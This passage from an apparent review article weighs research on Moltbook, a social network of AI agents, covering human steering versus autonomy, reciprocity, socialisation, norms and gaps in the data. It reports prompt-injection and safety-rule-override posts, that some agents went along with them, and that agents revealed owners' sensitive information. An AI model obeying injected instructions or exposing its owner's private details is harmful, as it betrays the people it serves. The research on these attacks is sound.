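| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2-fold | Probably started by a person |
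| "My human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the skill file |
| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

Li's most quoted finding is that no viral theme began with a clearly autonomous agent. But timing was known for only four of the agents that first posted these themes, and 15.3% of classified agents were autonomous. Four agents picked at random from that group would have about an even chance of including no autonomous ones.

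The declines after the restart aren't good evidence of human effort either. Talk of "my human" dropped almost fourfold, even though Li attributes that talk to the site's instructions. A topic can also decline because a joke has worn out. The verdict on hostility to humans depends entirely on such a decline, since the first agent to post it had a coefficient of 0.88.

The first appearance of a theme may prove little about where it came from, as the consciousness theme shows. Li searched for words such as "awareness" and "existence", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thought it too sophisticated to have come from an agent unaided, but language models routinely write such essays. The post was apparently by an agent called Dominus, and Lewis found that on the same night Dominus published a 601-character comment less than half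 a second after its previous one, much too fast for a person to have typed it. Its owner may still have told it what to write about.

Li may well be right that people started most of these themes. Stewart's findings and the money to be made from coins and apps both support that view, but the timing data add little further evidence.

### What regular timing leaves out

The rhythm of an account's posts is at best evidence about what triggered them. An owner can write "promote my coin on every visit" into SOUL.md, and the agent will do it at even intervals. Li's data include an extreme case of automation under human control. Four accounts posted 131,399 comments, about a third of all those collected up to 5 February, and nearly all on 5 February itself. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds. Li concluded that a person was running all four with a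 script.

Irregular posts can also be the agent's own. Lewis points out that a mention by another agent can wake an agent early, and that a closed laptop or an exhausted budget can keep it from posting for hours. An agent may also wake and decide not to post. One that wakes every four hours and posts at random on half of its visits will have a coefficient of about 0.71, which Li would call mixed. Lewis therefore accepts strict regularity, kept up day and night for a week, as strong evidence of automation, but treats irregularity as only a hint that a person was involved. That seems the right way to read Li's results, which identify some agents that were probably running on their own schedule but don't establish that people were behind the other 85%.

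### The case for studying the mixture

Schlicht wanted agents that carried their owners' influence, and there is a good scientific case for that too. The agents that will book, buy and negotiate for people will take instructions from their owners and pick up their habits. We would learn little about those agents from a network with no human steering.

Luo and colleagues compared posts by 10,659 agents with their owners' posts on X, using 43 features of subject, values, mood and style. On 37 of these, agents tended to resemble their own owners. The resemblance was slight, with a typical correlation of about 0.07, where 1 would be a perfect match. They cite an estimate of 0.10 to 0.15 for one person's writing style across two platforms. The link also held for agents with no public description, which suggests that it didn't come only from deliberate configuration, though owners' private SOUL.md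 files could explain some of it.

Some of these agents may simply have been their owners typing. To check, Luo and colleagues removed the 8.8% of agents that were probably human-run and, in a separate test, the 20.1% with a coefficient above 1.0. At least 32 of the 37 links remained each time. They also found that 34.6% of agents had revealed sensitive personal information about their owners, such as health or financial problems, which matters to owners whether or not a person chose the subject of the post.

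The reply also applies to questions about how agents react to what they read. If an agent obeys a hostile instruction in a post, the danger is the same whether a person or a model wrote it.

It does not support claims about what agents do unprompted, such as founding a religion or turning against people, because those claims require knowing that nobody told the agents to do it. It also does not cover people posing as agents, because they are not agents. Some later researchers have narrowed their claims accordingly. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* states that its data can't separate autonomous agents from human-directed or human-operated ones, and *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) limits its conclusions to text that reads as agent-like, whoever produced it.

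The most important question about steered agents is probably whether they stay within their owners' wishes. Researchers can't answer it from Moltbook either, because the site never collected the owners' instructions.

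## Whether the agents behaved like a society

Even if every post on Moltbook had been an agent's own work, the agents would not necessarily have formed a society. Calling them a society could mean that activity on the site follows the same statistical patterns as activity on a human forum, that agents answer one another, that contact changes how they behave afterwards, or that they come to share norms and enforce them. Each claim needs its own evidence, and researchers have good evidence for the first but much less for the others.

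### The statistics of a human forum

The largest study, by De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (revised October 2026), covers the site's first eight months. They collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 184,909 agents and compared the patterns with published results on Reddit and Twitter. They first removed 33,578 posts that spam bots had flooded, which made up 0.8% of all posts but held about half of the stored comments.

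Most posts drew little attention and a few drew a great deal, a heavy-tailed distribution familiar from human social networks. Attention also faded much as it does on Twitter. The researchers measured how much a post's comment total grew in each half-hour, as a fraction of the total so far, and found that this growth fell roughly in inverse proportion to the post's age. The fitted curve is somewhat steeper, so a ten-hour-old post grows at about a seventeenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post, rather than the tenth that exact inverse proportion would give.

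The clearest difference between Moltbook and Reddit was in upvotes. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it gets only about six times as many. Downvotes, the author's standing and contentious subjects did not explain the gap, and neither did votes stopping earlier than comments. A general reluctance to upvote wouldn't explain it either, because that would lower the totals for small and large discussions alike.

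Heavy tails are weak evidence of social life, because they can arise whenever attention attracts more attention. Suppose the feed favours busy posts, so that a post's chance of getting the next comment is proportional to the number it already has. A post with nine comments is then nine times as likely to get the next one as a post with one comment. As new posts keep arriving, this rule produces a few posts with a great many comments and many posts with very few, even if no agent ever reads another's comment.

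*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) reports a similar result outside Moltbook. In June 2026, thousands of agents used a public wiki to help one another pass a timed test. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. A model in which agents only copy what the wiki shows them reproduced the heavy-tailed distribution of the number of agents who met on each page. The heavy tail therefore could not show that the agents were helping one another, even though they were.

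*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) claims that there is more to Moltbook's network than unequal activity. It compares the network with randomised versions and finds significant differences on several measures. These differences rule out pure chance, but the feed could still explain them, since it steers agents towards some posts and away from others.

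### Who answers whom

A better sign of social life is whether agents reply to those who reply to them. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, studied the first three and a half days, with 6,159 active agents and 115,031 comments. Holtz drew a link from one agent to another if the first had ever replied to the second. Reciprocity, the share of links that had a link going back, was 19.7%.

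At that rate, about 200 of every 1,000 links are returned. Those 200 links form 100 mutual pairs, while each of the other 800 connects a pair in one direction only. That makes 900 pairs, of which 100, or 11%, are mutual. The same data therefore gives 20% when researchers count links and 11% when they count pairs.

Studies with longer windows found far less reciprocity. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reported 4.1% over nine days, *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported 2.9% over the first month, and *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reported 3.3% over 40 days. The 3.3% figure uses Holtz's definition, since 18,855 mutual pairs make 37,710 returned links out of 1,151,825. The other two papers don't make clear whether the pairs they refer to have a direction, so the table gives both readings.

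| Period | Agents | Reported reciprocity | Returned links per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27–31 January | 6,159 | 19.7% | 197 |
| 28 January–5 February | 27,269 | 4.1% | 41 or 79 |
| 27 January–28 February | 148,335 | 2.9% | 29 or 56 |
| 27 January–9 March | About 120,000 | 3.3% | 33 |

Differences in definition can therefore account for at most a factor of two. Most of the drop after the first days probably came from the site's growth and from flooding. An account that comments on posts by 10,000 agents adds 10,000 links, and hardly any of those agents will return them.

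The studies also seem to disagree about how often agents reply to one another. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 85.6% of threads with any comments, no comment had a reply, and that in 91.4% the original author never commented. But their crawler missed some nested replies, and many threads were too short to branch. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that only 13.2% of discussions with at least 25 comments had no replies to comments. The longest chain of replies was typically three comments deep, and bigger discussions grew wider rather than deeper.

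It is harder to judge whether the answers were relevant to the question. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a classifier trained on human arguments, which found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of cases and conflict in 0.01%. A comment that says thank you or asks for details can be relevant without arguing, so the 64.6% probably overstates how many answers were irrelevant. The conflict figure is also doubtful, because Feng and colleagues used a language model to detect open hostility, which should be rarer than disagreement, and found it in 3.6% of comments even under peaceful posts.

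Comparisons with people need similar care. The 22% that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite for Twitter is the share of follower relationships that are mutual, and following someone back is much easier than writing a reply. In *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by applying the same method to Moltbook and Reddit. They compared 17.7 million Moltbook comments posted up to 31 July with Reddit comments from the first half of 2008, when Reddit users had just gained the power to create their own forums. Mutual exchanges were less common on Moltbook, where it was more common for one account to comment on two others that never responded. The lack of reciprocity was therefore not just a product of the chaotic launch.

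Ting et al. (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, object that comparing agents with human networks is not very useful, because agents have different motivations and ways of communicating. The objection is fair up to a point. An agent that reads the replies to its post without answering may still have got what it needed from them, but what it writes next should show whether it did.

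### Whether contact changes an agent

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for socialisation among Moltbook's agents. They define it as a change in an agent's observable behaviour caused by sustained interaction, beyond the agent's own drift and the effects of outside events. Their data run to 8 February and contain 290,251 posts. They converted each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, to measure whether an agent's writing had moved closer in meaning to other writing.

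To test whether agents responded to feedback, the researchers took each agent's posts ten at a time. They checked whether the next ten posts became more like the three with the highest scores and less like the three with the lowest. Shuffling the scores at random gave almost the same result, with both centred on zero, so the agents did not seem to be learning what was popular.

To test the effect of contact, researchers compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on a post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The agent's writing shifted no more toward the post it had commented on than toward a random post from the same day.

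The shuffled and random comparisons make these good tests, but the tests have little power to detect a modest effect. The test of contact included only agents with at least 40 posts in the site's first twelve days, while the average author had written seven or eight. Its results therefore describe the most frequent posters, which are especially likely to be running on a fixed script. Ties are a problem for the feedback test because an agent can't learn much from posts with equal scores, and over half of all posts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' larger collection had no upvotes.

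Li and colleagues also published 45 posts asking agents to name influential accounts or notable posts. Fifteen got comments, and only one got valid references. The researchers conclude that the agents had no shared memory of which accounts were influential. They may be right, but the other 30 posts got no response, perhaps only because no agents noticed them.

Feng and colleagues concluded the opposite, that agents respond strongly to rewards. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. The share was about 60% among agents with the most karma (the site's running total of approval) and about 35% among those with little.

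Much of that difference could arise without any response to rewards. If an agent writes three posts and each is equally likely to be the top one, on average a third of its posts will come after the top one. For an agent with hundreds of posts, the average is close to half. Prolific agents therefore score higher automatically, and they probably have more karma as well. The excess over half may not reflect a response to rewards either. After 5 February, the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0%, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues, so an agent that joined early probably had its best chance of writing a popular post in its first days.

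Feng and colleagues also compared posts with the agents' descriptions of themselves. Of 9,214 agents, 71% wrote less like their descriptions after their most upvoted post. The study has no shuffled comparison for this test, though, and agents moved away from their descriptions during their first week anyway, so splitting an agent's history at almost any point would probably show some decline.

On 9 February, the day after Li and colleagues' data end, agents published 356,389 posts for mbc-20, a scheme for creating tokens by posting a line of code. That was 96% of the day's posts in Feng and colleagues' data. An agent that started minting would seem to have abandoned its persona, however many upvotes it had received. The description of the persona test doesn't mention removing such posts, whereas Li and colleagues dropped any post that appeared unchanged more than 1,000 times.

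Even taken at face value, the two findings are compatible, because an agent can drift away from its own description without drifting towards whatever earned it votes. It can also react to a post without any lasting change in its behaviour. In Feng and colleagues' data, 3.6% of comments under peaceful posts were hostile, compared with 13.7% under hostile posts. A language model that reads an angry thread tends to continue in the same tone, but that tone may not carry over to the next thread.

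Later work suggests that a community can also grow more alike through changes in its membership. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Kopteva, 2026) describes a study that tracked similarity within submolts week by week. Some submolts did converge, but the study linked this to which agents joined and which stayed. Few agents stayed long. About 124,000 were active in the busiest week of the launch, and De Marzo, Marin and Garcia saw that number fall by more than 90%.

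### Norms and rules

Zhang and colleagues make the boldest claim, that agents developed governance, economies and organised religion within three to five days. Their evidence is a count of keywords, including 99,952 mentions related to governance. The count shows that agents used the vocabulary of government, but not that any agent obeyed a rule because other agents had agreed on it.

Feng and colleagues looked for norms more directly. They sorted the posts in 189 submolts into groups by similarity, gave a language model the ten most typical posts in each group, and asked whether these followed a clear norm. In 130 submolts, the model judged that at least one group did. But agents that run on the same few models and read the same skill file will write alike even without a norm. A recurring format is a norm only if members expect it and object when someone breaks it.

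Some agents objected to the flood of token posts. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing mbc-20 in submolts unrelated to cryptocurrency, and 305 of them were complaints, such as "my feed is 90% JSON blobs". These complaints are the best evidence of a norm on Moltbook, but they were few compared with the nearly 600,000 token posts, and no study shows that they changed anyone's behaviour. Agents could have shown disapproval more easily by downvoting, but downvotes made up only 0.31% of the votes that De Marzo, Marin and Garcia analysed.

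Zerhoudi and colleagues think the site's instructions governed behaviour far more than the agents did. They compared activity before and after six changes to the files that agents download, using 41 archived copies. After the skill file banned cryptocurrency promotion in the main forum on 14 February, such posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day. But other posting fell too, so cryptocurrency's share of the forum only dropped from 40.5% to 35.7%.

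Their largest effect is also doubtful. On 8 February Moltbook limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first day, and the average newcomer's activity fell by 88%. Yet newcomers averaged 3.57 posts, so the site can't have enforced the limit strictly. The token rush began a day later and probably brought in agents that posted code and never commented. Instructions may plausibly matter more than social pressure, but these comparisons can't separate the effect of the new rule from the effect of different agents joining.

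Agents did not keep to a submolt's subject either. In the same data, m/travel contained no posts about travel, and m/chess covered many subjects but not chess. Di Ciocco and colleagues used embeddings to measure how far each forum's content lay from its name. The average distance was 0.55 on Moltbook and 0.46 on Reddit, and over six months it grew on Moltbook while staying fairly steady on Reddit. The distance should have shrunk if agents had been learning which posts belonged in which forum.

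### Toxic posts and flooding

*Humans welcome to observe*, an early study by Jiang and colleagues, found that toxicity was concentrated in political and economic discussion, according to the summary in *The Moltbook Files* (2026). Zhang and colleagues classed only 0.47% of posts as openly anti-human and 9.92% as favourable to humans.

Zhang and colleagues also report that posts containing attacks, such as attempts to talk agents out of their safety rules, scored six times higher than normal posts. Four posts with scores between 585,886 and 730,718 contribute more than half of the attack posts' combined score. Those scores far exceed the number of agents in the data, 27,269, and one agent had published working code for casting many votes at once. The scores are therefore better evidence that the voting system was broken than that agents liked rebellion. The replies are better evidence of how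 agents reacted to attacks. About 4.9% of replies went along with the attack, while 7.5% warned against it or reported it.

A few accounts dominate Li and colleagues' data, as they did in Ning Li's timing study. By 8 February, three accounts had written about a quarter of all comments. The busiest, EnronEnjoyer, also wrote one of the four top-scoring attack posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) documents people getting past the site's checks on agents to run large spam and prompt injection campaigns. The flooding therefore doesn't show that interacting with one another made the agents behave badly.

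### What no dataset records

The collections of posts are less complete than their size suggests. Feng and colleagues have more than 356,000 token posts from 9 February alone. Zerhoudi and colleagues single out a smaller surge, to 148,897 posts a day on 11 and 12 February, which suggests that their crawler missed much of the earlier one.

More crawling could fix that, but it would not recover what Moltbook never made public. Di Ciocco and colleagues acknowledge that they generally don't know an agent's model, prompts, memory or tools. Some profiles name a model, and *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) draws on a collection that includes these self-reports. But only 1.5% of the descriptions that Zerhoudi and colleagues read named one, and nobody can check whether they were right. The data also lack the owners'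 instructions and any record of what an agent had read before it wrote. The wiki that De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia studied did preserve what each agent could see, so they could test copying directly.

If two agents exchange comments and then begin to write alike, one may have influenced the other. But their owners may also have switched to the same new model or edited their SOUL.md files after reading the same advice, or both agents may have read a popular post that neither mentioned. The public record would look the same in every case. Li and colleagues compared agents with random posts from the same day, which removes trends that affect the whole site but not changes that reach only some owners.

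The same gap limits what researchers can conclude from the negative results. An agent instructed in its SOUL.md to promote one product will ignore its upvotes even if it is capable of learning from them. Researchers can't tell how many of the unresponsive agents had such instructions, so the lack of adaptation on Moltbook doesn't establish that agents with other instructions, or a better memory, would fail to adapt.
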